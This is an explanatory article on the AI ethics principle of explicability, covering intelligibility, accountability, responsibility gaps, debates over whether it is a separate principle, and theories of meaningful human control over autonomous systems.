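# Explicability in AI: intelligible systems and the people who answer for them

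## What explicability means

Explicability is the principle that an artificial intelligence (AI) system should be intelligible and that someone should be accountable for how it works. A system is intelligible if someone can explain how it works. The European Union's high-level expert group on AI lists explicability as one of four values for the field, along with respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm and fairness. It matters most for machine learning, where a system derives its rules from data and its engineers may be unable to say what those rules are.

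*Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* (Umbrello and van de Poel, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary tax office. The office wants software that picks out the returns its civil servants should examine for fraud. It chooses an artificial neural network, a program made of simple units joined by weighted connections. Input units take in facts about each taxpayer, such as the amount owed, the exemptions claimed, any earlier suspicion of fraud, and perhaps age, sex and home address. Hidden units combine these facts, and an output unit gives a yes or a no. The network adjusts the weights itself during training, without a programmer setting them. Training continues until the network's choices resemble those of experienced civil servants or, if the office feeds back the results of its investigations, until it selects the returns most likely to be fraudulent.

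To avoid unfair discrimination, the office can leave out ethnicity, and postal codes too, since an address may stand in for ethnicity. It can also check that the training returns are representative and that the civil servants whose judgments the network copies were not prejudiced. Even then, Umbrello and van de Poel argue, the office has no guarantee that the network will be fair. An observer might correctly describe the trained network as following a biased rule that no one encoded. They call such a bias emergent, because it is an unforeseen result of the learning, and opaque, because inspecting the network may not reveal it. They do not think the problem is hopeless. The office could, for example, train the network to select fairly as well as to find fraud. But someone must first decide which kinds of unfairness to measure, so the training would not target a bias that no one had thought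 of.

### Two questions

The definition of explicability comes from *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), in which a committee of experts drafted an ethical framework for AI in Europe. It has two parts: intelligibility, which answers the question "how does it work?", and accountability, which answers "who is responsible for the way it works?" In the tax office, the first question is why the network flagged this return and not the neighbour's. The second is who has to answer for that, at the office or at the firm that built the software.

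They arrived at the definition by comparing six existing sets of principles:

- the Asilomar AI Principles, which grew out of a conference in January 2017;
- the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI;
- the general principles of the IEEE, an engineers' association;
- a statement by the European Commission's advisory group on ethics;
- five principles from a committee of the British House of Lords;
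- the tenets of the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies, academics and civil society groups.

Together these six documents contain 47 principles. Floridi and colleagues sorted them under the four headings that bioethicists commonly use, which are beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. Most fitted, but the four headings did not cover a demand found in all six documents, that people be able to understand the decisions of AI systems and hold someone to account for them. Floridi and colleagues added a fifth heading for this demand. Comparing the documents cannot settle whether it deserves to be a separate principle.

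The value of the agreement among the six documents depends partly on how they were chosen. In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) explain that they took only recent documents about AI's effect on society as a whole, from reputable organisations of at least national scope. They concede that every document came from a global initiative or a western liberal democracy. The documents also used different terms for what the framework puts under one heading, including "transparency", "accountability", "intelligibility" and systems that are "understandable and interpretable". The two papers even differ over the European advisory group's term, which appears as "accountability" in the first and "transparency" in the second. The comparison is decent evidence that people who draft AI principles share a worry, but weaker evidence that they want the same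 thing done about it.

Umbrello and van de Poel define explicability more strictly. A system's inner workings must be intelligible, and at least one agent must be accountable for them, meaning that the agent understands how the system works and is therefore responsible for what it does. The same agent must be able to explain how the system works and be responsible for it, whereas the looser definition would let an engineer do the first and a minister the second.

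*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) also requires at least one responsible human, as part of a theory of control developed mainly with weapons in mind. Under its tracing condition, a system's behaviour must lead back to at least one human who understands the system and the responsibility it brings. Under its tracking condition, the behaviour must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts. Control requires both, and a system can meet one without the other. An engineer at the tax office might fully understand, and accept responsibility for, a network that selects returns by postal code instead of responding to signs of fraud, as it should. Or the network might select the right returns while no one at the office understood it.

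### What makes a system opaque

Opacity is the lack of intelligibility, and it is always relative to a person. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* discusses a definition by the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything relevant about it. What is relevant depends on what the person is trying to do. So whether the tax network is opaque depends on who is trying to understand it and for what purpose.

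The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), distinguished three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy. The tax office may decline to publish which facts its network weighs, and it has a respectable motive, since people who know what triggers a flag can arrange their returns to avoid one. The second is lack of technical skill. If the office published every weight in the network, nearly all taxpayers would still not understand how it works, though a rich one could hire somebody to study the file. The third is the mismatch between machine learning's mathematical optimisation over many variables and the way humans reason. Disclosure and training do not remove this mismatch, because an engineer who has both still faces it.

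A toy version of the network shows where the engineer's advantage over the taxpayer lies and where it gives out. Suppose the network is a single unit of the kind called a perceptron, which adds up its weighted inputs and answers yes if the sum exceeds a threshold. Each of three inputs is either 1 or 0. Let *a* be 1 if the taxpayer claims a certain exemption, *b* be 1 if the office has suspected her before, and *c* be 1 if she owes an unusually large sum. Suppose training has produced this rule:

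flag the return if 2*a* + 3*b* + 2*c* > 4

The engineer can explain that the network flags everyone previously under suspicion who also claims the exemption or owes a large sum, and no one else. She can check this in a minute because there are only eight possible combinations of inputs. The taxpayer has only a letter announcing an inquiry. The system is clear to the engineer but entirely opaque to the taxpayer because of secrecy, and perhaps also some lack of skill.

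A network may have thousands of such units arranged in layers, each layer feeding the next. Each sum is still as easy as the one above, but the engineer can no longer explain the result in a sentence. As Creel points out, a person given the weights and the input could in principle trace each unit's response to a case and predict the result. That person still would not know why the network classified the case as it did, or how much each unit contributed.

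Creel examines what skilled, well-informed people can fail to know about a system they built or use, leaving aside secrecy and lack of skill. She names three things a person can know about: the algorithm, its realisation in code, and the particular run.

What she calls functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. A machine learning system has at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that results from it. The tax office's engineer picked the first and could describe it from a textbook. The second selects the returns and contains any emergent bias.

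Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Programmers can write the same algorithm in many ways, and the code may not do what they think it does. In Creel's example, cosmologists ran the same model in two standard software packages, compared the results and found coding errors that their colleagues had been unaware of. At the tax office, the code might treat an empty field as a zero, so that a taxpayer who skipped a question counts as one who answered "none", and no description of the algorithm would show this.

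The particular run includes the actual data and machine. Creel discusses the risk scores that courts use in bail and sentencing decisions, which often rely on a person's number of earlier arrests. Where police arrest members of one racial group more readily than others for the same conduct, the scores carry that bias into the courtroom. A reader would not find it in the algorithm or the code without knowing how the data were collected. The tax office is open to the same bias, because "earlier suspicion of fraud" records whom its own inspectors chose to suspect. If they concentrated on one district for ten years, the network receives more records of suspicion about the people who live there, even if it does not receive their postal codes.

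Creel argues that none of the three kinds of knowledge guarantees another, and that one may be enough for a given task. A taxpayer contesting a flag needs above all to know about the run, specifically which facts the network had about her and whether they were correct. An auditor who suspects a bias against a whole group needs to know the learned algorithm and the history of the data. This makes the demand for one person who understands the system harder to meet than it first appears. The engineer may know the code, and a long-serving inspector may know how old suspicions got into the files, without either knowing what the other knows.

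### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

Floridi and colleagues use the word "responsible" to explain accountability. The two terms are nearly interchangeable in ordinary speech, but they mean different things once something goes wrong. Suppose the network flags an honest taxpayer, who spends a year and most of her savings clearing her name.

Accountability is a relation between two parties in which one must explain and justify its conduct to the other and may face consequences. The head of the tax office is accountable in this sense to a minister, a parliamentary committee or a court. Holding the post makes the head accountable, regardless of what they knew about the network.

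People are morally responsible when others can fairly praise or blame them, and holding a post is not enough to make them so. According to Matthias in *The responsibility gap* (2004), the usual conditions are that the person knows the particular facts surrounding the action and can decide freely among suitable alternatives. Matthias also observes that calling people responsible can mean either that they should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs when asked, or that resentment, gratitude, censure or praise toward them is appropriate. The first sense is close to accountability, and the second is moral responsibility proper.

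Legal liability is what the law makes a party pay or suffer, and its conditions vary by branch of law. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that strict liability, which does not depend on fault, requires only fairly simple causal control over events. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

The wrongly flagged taxpayer might therefore receive compensation from the state although no official deserves blame. The head of the office might give a committee a satisfactory account and not be censured. An engineer who noticed an odd pattern in the flags and kept quiet might deserve considerable blame, yet no procedure might ever hold him responsible. Existing rules can also, as *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* describes, make no one liable or make the wrong party liable, such as the human operator who happened to be nearest. At the tax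 office, that operator would be the clerk who signed the letter.

Intelligibility bears more directly on accountability than on blame. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* distinguishes accountability from culpability, the just attribution of blame, and links problems with accountability to systems that no one can explain. An official who cannot find out why the network flagged a return has little to tell the committee. Whether he is also to blame depends on what he could have known and done beforehand.

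### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap occurs when a system causes harm and no one can fairly be held responsible. Matthias introduced the idea with an argument about control. He begins with ordinary machines, where responsibility follows control. The manufacturer specifies in the operating manual what the machine will do, and so passes control to the operator. The operator is then responsible for any damage the machine does while behaving as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it departs from the specification.

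A machine that learns doesn't fit this arrangement, because the rules it acts by can change after it leaves the factory. One of Matthias's examples is a lift in an office tower that adapts to traffic in the building. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and a costly meeting goes ahead without him. The manufacturer could perhaps prove that the lift's average waiting time will approach the best possible, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait, because the lift had changed its own settings. No operator gave a wrong command. Nor can the wait be put down to a defect, because a lift that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

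The tax office fits the pattern. The civil servant followed up the flags as instructed, the engineer used a sound learning method and checked the data, and the head of the office bought a product that had passed its tests. Each can truthfully say that the bias was not foreseeable.

The strength of Matthias's argument depends on when the network stops learning. If the office trains it once and then fixes the weights, the engineer can try it on thousands of sample returns before any taxpayer receives a letter. Matthias allows for such tests, though he stresses that they reveal only indirectly what a network has learned. If the network goes on learning from each year's investigations, it will have changed since it was tested, and his case is much stronger. He also grants, in a footnote about the lift, that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warning of its dangers.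 That concession may matter more than he suggests, because someone at the tax office decided to let a program with unpredictable errors choose whom to investigate, and that decision was under human control even if the errors were not. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* is one of several works that deny that autonomous systems must lead to a responsibility gap.

Some writers use the term more broadly. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* also applies it to situations where responsibility is merely hard to attribute. If forty contractors worked on the tax software, it may take months to discover who chose the training data, but better records would solve that problem. In the cases that worried Matthias, an investigator could reconstruct every decision and still find no one it would be fair to blame.

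### Accountable agents and AI agents

Holding the machine itself responsible does not fill the gap. Matthias says that we must attribute the errors of learning machines to the machines, and *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* mentions a proposal to treat AI systems as bearers of responsibility in the way we treat organisations. But saying that an error originated in the network only identifies its source, and the taxpayer still has no one who owes her an explanation. Floridi and colleagues instead begin to write of holding the technology accountable, then correct themselves in the same sentence to "the people and organisations developing and deploying it".

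The word "agent" can cause confusion here because it has two meanings. An accountable agent is an identifiable person or organisation that must answer for a system's operation. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or making purchases. The second usage has a long history. Matthias used the term "autonomous agents" for the programs that index the web for search engines and for computer-driven vacuum cleaners. Suppose the tax office replaces its network with an AI agent that reads each return, requests the bank records and sends the letter that opens an inquiry. The office would still need an accountable agent, even though the software carried out every step that harmed the honest taxpayer.

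That agent could be the tax office itself, since organisations can owe explanations and pay damages. An office can therefore be accountable for a network that none of its employees understands. The tracing condition is stricter on this point, because it requires at least one human being.

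## The case for explicability as a principle of its own

People who want explicability to stand as a separate principle argue that an organization needs some understanding of an AI system to answer for it properly. A tax office can answer for a network that none of its staff understands, but they consider that kind of accountability hollow because the office cannot tell whether it is treating people well.

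### Enabling the other four principles

Floridi and colleagues begin by pointing out that a small fraction of humanity designs the AI systems that are transforming daily life for nearly everyone else. In bioethics, a doctor gives the treatment and a patient receives it, but with AI, they write, "we" could be either one, depending on the circumstances and on who "we" are. How AI works is also often invisible to everyone except experts, and sometimes to experts too. They add explicability to the four bioethical principles because they think people cannot apply those principles to AI without it, and they argue this for each of the four.

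To do good with AI and avoid doing harm, people must be able to understand what good or harm a system is doing, and how. A much-discussed medical case shows why accurate predictions may not be enough. Researchers trained a model on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and it learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. That was true of the patients in the records, but only because hospitals had treated them aggressively in intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home. Checking the predictions against the same records would not have exposed the error, because the same pattern appeared in them, so someone had to look at what the model had learned. The developers could correct the rule about asthma once they knew of it, but they worried that there might be other faulty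 rules they had not noticed.

Floridi and colleagues understand autonomy as the power to decide which decisions to hand over to an AI and to take them back later, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot. People can make that choice well only if they know how the AI would act in their place. This requires less understanding of the system than the pneumonia case does, because a pilot needs to know what the autopilot will do in a crosswind but may not need to know how it computes that.

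Justice requires that the people and organisations behind a system answer for a bad outcome, and to do so they need some understanding of why it happened. This is the only step that links the two halves of explicability, because here accountability depends on intelligibility.

The argument is convincing up to a point, but it uses "understanding" in three senses. For benefit and harm, it means knowing a system's effects on society; for autonomy, knowing how the system is likely to behave; and for justice, knowing what caused a particular outcome. A regulator could have any one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. The argument shows that applying the four principles to AI requires some understanding of the system, but not that somebody must always know its inner workings.

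A defender can go further and argue that explicability forbids something the other four principles do not. Suppose a doctor uses the pneumonia model knowing that nobody has been able to check what else it learned, and by luck every patient recovers. The doctor has still acted recklessly, and the argument succeeds if none of the other four principles explains why that was wrong.

Floridi and colleagues also propose how Europe might put the principle into practice. Individuals should be able to get "a factual, direct, and clear explanation" of how a system reached a socially significant decision, under rules that each industry works out with its professional associations. Courts should be able to examine algorithmic decisions, even if companies have to disclose commercially sensitive information. Auditors should look for unfair bias. People whom AI has wronged should have a means of redress,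 perhaps with an AI ombudsperson, a guided complaints process and compulsory liability insurance for some products. Floridi and colleagues expect redress to rely on the rules about explanation.

Some of these tools, though, require little explanation of how a system works. An insurer can set premiums from past claims. Where disclosure would endanger national security, the principle's proposers suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party show cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A tax office might use one to prove to a court that it had run the same program on every return, without showing the judge how the program made its choices. The proposers therefore allow for some accountability without much intelligibility.

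### What the European expert group accepts

The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent body set up by the European Commission, adopted explicability in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published on 8 April 2019 (Ó Fathaigh, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, 2019). The group calls explicability crucial for building and keeping users' trust. It says that processes should be transparent, that organisations should be open about what their AI systems can do and are for, and that decisions should be explainable, "to the extent possible", to the people they affect directly or indirectly. Without such information, it says, nobody can properly contest a decision.

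The words "to the extent possible" matter because the group accepts that no one can always explain why a model produced a given output. For these "black box" cases, it says other measures may be necessary, namely "traceability, auditability and transparent communication on system capabilities". The system as a whole must still respect fundamental rights. How much explicability a system needs depends on the context and on how serious a wrong output would be. The group also set a transparency requirement, which it links closely to the principle. PANELFIT's *Transparency*, a guidance page from a European project on the ethics and law of information technology, quotes the requirement as covering the data, the system and the business models.

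This fallback is much weaker than it sounds. An office that keeps full records, admits auditors and publishes its network's error rates could satisfy it even if nobody could say why the network flagged a particular return. The proviso about fundamental rights is also hard to apply when no one can explain a network's choices, because the office can then look for discrimination only in the pattern of its outputs. The wording describes what people must be able to learn and contest but leaves out Floridi and colleagues' second question, which is who has to answer them.

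### One agent who understands

Umbrello and van de Poel offer no such fallback. They require at least one agent who understands how the system works and is "thus responsible for its actions". If "thus" means that responsibility follows from understanding, the inference fails, because someone can understand a system without being responsible for what it does. The converse fails too, since people can be responsible for systems they don't understand.

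An outside auditor might spend six months studying the tax network and come to understand it better than anyone at the office. She did not build it, cannot switch it off and has no say in whether the office uses it. If it later ruins an honest taxpayer, she must answer for the quality of her audit and for any fault she found but did not report, but she is not responsible for the flag. The owner of the firm that sold the network might understand nothing about it because he never asked how it worked. His ignorance is a poor excuse, because he could and should have asked.

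Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, traces the two usual conditions for responsibility, control and knowledge, back to Aristotle. The auditor has the knowledge but no control, while the owner has some control but lacks the knowledge. The owner can still be blamed if he is at fault for his ignorance, since Baum, Mantel and colleagues point out in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that such a person can be indirectly responsible for the consequences.

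The inference therefore also needs the premise that the agent who understands the system has power over it. That premise makes the inference much better, because someone who knows what the network is doing to people, and could stop it but lets it run, cannot plead ignorance or helplessness. The requirement then amounts to asking organisations to find the person with authority over a system and make sure that person understands it. This is sensible, but the organisation has to arrange it, because making the system intelligible will not by itself put anyone in charge.

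### From a value to a list of design requirements

Umbrello and van de Poel write for engineers, who cannot build "explicability" until someone specifies what it consists of. They use a values hierarchy, a diagram with a value at the top, norms for how designers should serve that value in the middle, and concrete design requirements at the bottom. For the middle level, they borrow seven principles from work on AI for social good.

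Two of the seven serve explicability. One asks for transparent purposes and for explanations fitted to the person who receives them. The other, "human-friendly semanticisation", concerns giving meaning to things, which AI can automate in ways that don't match how people understand them. Umbrello and van de Poel add that these norms will sometimes rule out a machine learning technique. They treat explicability as a boundary condition that a design must satisfy to be minimally acceptable, unlike a goal such as public health, which designers should promote as far as they can. They also want monitoring and redesign throughout a system's life, since a system that learns may lose the values its designers gave it.

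Their own worked example is Corona Datenspende, a German app through which people donated their smartwatch data to help track COVID-19. They define explicability for the app but draw the full hierarchy only for the prevention of harm. A few months later, *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI* (Umbrello, Capasso and colleagues, 2021) gave a hierarchy for explicability, with a care robot called PHAROS 2.0 as the example. The robot coaches older people through physical exercises at home. It uses neural networks to recognise which exercise a person is doing and how well, recommends further exercises and reports to medical staff.

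They derive two requirements from the norm that explanations should fit their receivers. The robot should automatically recognise whether it is dealing with a patient or medical staff, and switch its interface accordingly. They take the other norm to require explanations of adjustable length, from a full narrative to a terse remark. A patient might hear that she should bend her knees less today, while her physiotherapist sees the measurements behind that advice.

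These features are useful, but they cover only part of the value. Suppose the robot recommends an exercise that is wrong for a man with a bad hip, and he falls. All three requirements concern how the robot presents information. They do not make the neural networks easier to understand, and a robot could give each listener a well-judged explanation that did not describe how it had reached its advice. They also do not identify who must answer for the fall. Umbrello and colleagues ask for at least one human who is accountable for how the system works, though they no longer say that this person must understand it. They also observe that such robots spread trust among health services, staff, outside suppliers and policymakers. That makes it more important to settle who is accountable, which should not be left to a diagram of product features.

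### Reasons for the person who decides

The case for combining intelligibility and accountability in one principle depends on showing why a person who answers for a decision needs to understand the system behind it. Baum and colleagues try to show this for moral responsibility.

Baum and colleagues give the example of Herbert, a human resources manager, and April, a Black woman who applies for a management post. If Herbert turns her down because of her race and gender, he is to blame. But if a fully automated system ranks her last for the same reason, April is in much the same position as the victim of a natural disaster, with nobody to blame and nobody who owes her an apology. Baum and colleagues find this unjust, since many people set up and used the system that harmed her. They also think that managers who risk blame will take more care.

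April could blame the developers or whoever bought the system, but Baum and colleagues argue that this often fails. So many people contribute that it may be impossible to single one out, and perhaps none of them could have foreseen this particular output. The makers may also have done nothing wrong, if the system is the least biased that anyone could build. Baum and colleagues therefore want the system only to recommend and Herbert to decide.

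Giving Herbert the decision is not enough, because a person is directly responsible for an action only if they can know what they are doing under the description that matters. Someone who flips a light switch and, through a freak fault, electrocutes a neighbour knows that she is turning on a light but has no way of knowing that she is electrocuting anyone. Herbert is in the same position if he follows a system that has a hidden bias even though a trustworthy body has accredited it. He knows that he is rejecting April, but he cannot know that he is discriminating against her. If he could see that the system had weighed her college, hobbies and postal code, he might realise that the college is historically Black and start to doubt the recommendation.

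Herbert is in a worse position when he and the system disagree. He has read the leading applications and puts April in the top three for her work experience, grades and knowledge of a foreign language. The system does not. It may be biased, or it may have detected that candidates with these strengths soon leave for better jobs. Without the system's reasons, Herbert cannot tell which, and whatever he decides will be arbitrary. Baum and colleagues conclude that an unexplained recommendation is pointless when Herbert and the system agree, and that when they disagree and his own reasons are not conclusive, the lack of explanation deprives him of knowledge that his responsibility depends on.

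Agreement has some value, since a matching second opinion is some evidence of being right. Baum and colleagues also concede that track records can sometimes settle a disagreement. A more serious difficulty for the argument is that Herbert knows such systems may have hidden biases. If he follows one anyway, April could perhaps blame him for taking that risk with her application. But she could not blame him for discriminating against her, which is the wrong she suffered, so the argument still holds for that wrong.

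Before Herbert decides, Baum and colleagues want him to have the system's "motivating reasons", meaning the few most relevant pieces of information that it actually relied on, whether or not they were true. He does not need to understand the network as a whole. They allow exceptions where there is no time for an explanation, as may be the case in a self-driving car, or where little is at stake, as with film recommendations.

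### Answers for the people affected

On this argument, Herbert needs the explanation so that he knows what he is doing. Coeckelbergh agrees that people who use AI need explanations for that reason, and adds that they also owe explanations to people like April. He argues that a person is responsible both for something and to someone, whom he calls the responsibility patient. A judge who lengthens a sentence on the recommendation of software owes the defendant reasons, and she cannot give them if she does not know why the software recommended it. He makes a similar point about the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, after which the companies could not easily explain to the families of the dead what had happened. If those affected cannot ask for an explanation, others may ask on their behalf.

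On this view a human being has to do the explaining, and technical methods for making AI explainable matter because they help that person do it. Coeckelbergh accepts a selective explanation, since people explaining their own decisions choose what the listener wants and needs to know rather than reciting every cause. A system has to be transparent enough for someone to give such an explanation, and he recommends asking the people affected what kind they want. Some systems, such as those used in high-frequency trading or missile defence, act too fast for anyone to give reasons. In those cases, he thinks society should consider whether to allow so much automation at all.

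Coeckelbergh makes the strongest case for explicability as a principle of its own, because the duty he describes does not depend on results. A taxpayer may be entitled to know why the office picked her even if the inquiry clears her within a week and costs her nothing, and even if the network treats everyone fairly. It remains unclear how much intelligibility the duty requires. An official could tell her what information the office held about her, how often the network's flags turn out to be right and how to appeal. That would satisfy some people, but not someone who wants to know why the network chose her and not her neighbour. If the network is large, the official may have no way to find out.

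### Whether four principles are enough

Critics in medical ethics and AI ethics accept that explanations matter but deny that explicability is a fifth principle, because they think the four principles of bioethics already cover it. The philosopher Scott Robbins goes further and calls such a principle misdirected.

These critics define a principle as a general norm that supports other moral standards. When people say why they want an AI system to be explicable, they cite one of the other four principles. Respect for autonomy already includes informed consent, which requires the doctor to disclose the relevant facts and the patient to understand them. Justice requires at least that like cases be treated alike, and someone has to examine a system to see whether it does this. Avoiding harm requires knowing the risks, and exposing patients to a danger that nobody has examined already violates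 non-maleficence, so the critics can also explain what is wrong in the cases of the lucky doctor and the pneumonia model. When a more accurate system is harder to explain, they see a conflict between beneficence and one of the other three, and no need for a fifth principle.

The critics see nothing wrong with an unexplained system when none of the four principles is at stake, and they suggest software that times traffic lights as a possible case. Floridi's own earlier work with Matteo Turilli also supports them, since it describes transparency as a condition that can enable or impair ethical principles, not as an ethical principle in itself.

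Defenders reply that the critics expect too much of a principle. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who introduced the four principles in 1979, originally placed them midway between grand moral theory and practical rules. People who disagreed about theory could still accept them and use them to make decisions. Explicability fits that description, because any plausible moral theory will require professionals to understand their tools well enough to answer for what they do with them. It also doesn't matter that explicability serves the other principles. The bioethicist Joseph DeMarco proposed a "mutuality principle" that does the same, since it requires people to avoid conflicts among the four and make them support one another. The critics can answer that Beauchamp later described principles as the most general standards of conduct, a definition that explicability probably doesn't meet.

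The defenders face a further difficulty, because doctors are opaque too. Much clinical judgment rests on hunches that doctors cannot put into words, and a principle that ruled out all such judgment would rule out most of medicine. The defenders answer that even when a doctor cannot state the reasons for a judgment, others can often find them in the training and professional norms that shaped it, and that a neural network's output has no comparable background. This answer is plausible for a standard diagnosis but less so for an unusual hunch, which may owe little to anything the doctor was taught.

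In practice, the two sides would demand explanations in nearly the same cases. The critics admit that it is hard to be sure a system is harmless without understanding it. For example, software that moves urgent scans to the front of a radiologist's queue looks harmless, but it makes other patients wait, and it may make some groups wait more often than others. The disagreement about intelligibility is mostly about classification. On accountability, the defenders have a better case than they usually make. Bioethics could assume that an identifiable doctor would answer to the patient. AI removes that assumption, so a principle that requires someone to answer in the doctor's place adds something the original four principles did not need to state.

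### Explicability for weapons

Outside medicine, the critics' argument is harder to apply. Weapons exist to do harm, so a duty to do no harm can't be the reason to require that they be explicable, although the laws of war might provide one. *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, by the arms control campaign group Article 36, treats explicability as a basic ethical principle that could become a legal requirement for weapons with autonomous functions.

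Article 36 starts from the problem that a commander who cannot understand how a weapon works is less able to predict what it will do, and that it is harder to hold anyone to account afterwards. Civilian law already requires explicability in automated data processing, both in the systems themselves and in the response to people they harm. Article 36 argues that a similar rule for weapons, as part of a wider set of rules, would ban outright weapons that function in certain ways. It would also give states something to check when they review weapons under development, and help courts judge how people had used the weapons that remained legal.

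According to Wood, the International Committee of the Red Cross and the US Department of Defense have named explainability as a key factor in the responsible use of AI in war. In a podcast, Article 36 also called for a ban on weapons whose effects users cannot predict well enough to make the legal decisions required of them. But predicting a weapon's behaviour is different from explaining it. An opaque weapon might be predictable enough to escape the ban if it had behaved consistently in thousands of trials. The commander who used it would have had good grounds to expect the right result, but if it struck a hospital, the commander still could not tell a tribunal why.

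## Control by human reasons: the tracking and tracing conditions

A commander's inability to tell a tribunal why a weapon struck a hospital does not settle whether the commander was in control of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to define control for such cases. Campaigners and diplomats had been calling for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons for several years. The phrase means control that keeps humans morally responsible for what an autonomous system does, but there was no detailed theory of it, so engineers did not know what to design.

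Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base control on a connection between human reasons and the machine's behaviour that can hold at a distance, and they take their model for it from the philosophy of free will. In their view, a person's presence isn't enough for control, because that person's whole job may be to press a button whenever a light comes on. It also isn't enough that someone's deliberate actions make a real difference to the outcome, since that person may have no idea what the machine can do. But control doesn't require anyone to be near the machine or to approve each of its actions.

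### Guidance control

The tracking and tracing conditions are modeled on the theory of guidance control that Fischer and Ravizza (1998) developed in *Responsibility and Control*. The theory is compatibilist, meaning that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes like everything else in nature. This suits the subject of machines because, if responsibility depended on a special human power to escape causation, handing any part of a decision to a machine might remove that responsibility.

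A person has guidance control over an action if the process that led to it, called the "mechanism", is moderately responsive to reasons and is the person's own. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, explain responsiveness with the example of someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. The buyer must be able to recognise good reasons not to buy in a pattern that makes sense. Someone who could see that $5 million was too much but not that $6 million was too would fail this test. The requirement for acting on reasons is weaker. The same mechanism need only lead the buyer, in at least one possible situation, to see a sufficient reason not to buy and to refrain because of it. Fischer and Ravizza call this responsiveness "moderate" because it lies between a strong version, which they think demands too much of people, and a weak one, which demands too little.

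An agoraphobic fails on responsiveness if he sees somebody in trouble in the street and accepts that he ought to help, but cannot make himself go out. A victim of brainwashing fails on ownership because, although her behaviour may respond to reasons, those reasons are someone else's. People own a mechanism only if they see that their decisions affect the world and that others may therefore react morally to them, and have suitable evidence for both beliefs. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that the coin is random and can't blame it for the result.

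The coin case is the closest to AI because part of the decision happens outside the person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise treat an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act. They turn responsiveness to reasons into the tracking condition and ownership into the tracing condition.

The borrowed theory of guidance control has a weakness. Todd and Tognazzini imagine Tony, who recognises everybody's pain as a reason not to slap them, except one person's. Tony slaps that person. His mechanism responds to reasons in general, so he seems to have guidance control, yet it looks unfair to blame him when he could not recognise the reason that applied. One repair would be to require that he could recognise that specific reason. An AI system could similarly respond well to reasons in general but miss the one that matters to a particular taxpayer.

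### Nozick's conditionals

The idea of tracking comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it in 1981 to explain what knowledge is. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give an example of a belief that is true and well supported but isn't knowledge. Someone watching Federer play Nadal in a Wimbledon final goes to make coffee, comes back, sees Federer serving for the match and switches off, sure that he has won. But rain had stopped play, and the BBC was showing last year's final, which Federer also won. Play later resumes and Federer wins, so her belief is true, but she based it on footage of a different match.

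On Nozick's account, a person S knows a proposition P if:

1. P is true;
2. S believes P;
3. if P were false, S would not believe P;
4. if P were true, S would believe P.

The viewer fails the third condition, because she would have believed that Federer had won even if he had lost. Barrington explains that the third condition concerns only the closest situations in which P is false, and the fourth only nearby situations in which P is true.

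Nozick also had to hold the method of forming the belief fixed. Baumann quotes Nozick's example in *Is Knowledge Safe?* of a grandmother who sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill, her family would tell her he was fine, so she would still believe it. But she knows he is well, because she is looking at him and would have noticed by looking if he were not.

For a military system, P might be "there are children at the target". The system tracks this fact if it would report children when they were present and not when they were absent. It does not have to understand what a child is or why children matter. The mercury in a thermometer tracks temperature in the same sense. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say explicitly that a system does not need a general capacity for moral understanding.

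Holding the method fixed matters for machines too, because the "system" may include people. If an alert clerk at the tax office caught most of the bad flags, the office as a whole would track fraud better than its network does, but only while that clerk stayed in the job.

### Tracking facts and reasons

The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to both human moral reasons and facts, so that if either changed, the behaviour would have to change too. A weapon is not under control if it detects children perfectly but fires anyway, or if its commanders have set it to spare children but its sensors can't detect them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that this responsiveness must be demonstrable and verifiable, however many layers of software separate the humans from the result.

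The tax office could easily overlook the requirement that its system respond to human reasons. Suppose the minister decides that first-time filers who make honest mistakes deserve a reminder instead of an inquiry. A network with fixed weights will keep flagging those people. It might still find errors as well as before, but the office would have to retrain it or filter its output before the selection responded to the new reason.

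Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use a program that tells wolves from huskies to show how a system can get good results while tracking the wrong thing. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained the program on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it labelled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like. It could be right about every wolf in the snow and still not track wolves, because it would also label a husky in the snow a wolf. Ribeiro et al. built in this flaw on purpose, to see whether people would notice it.

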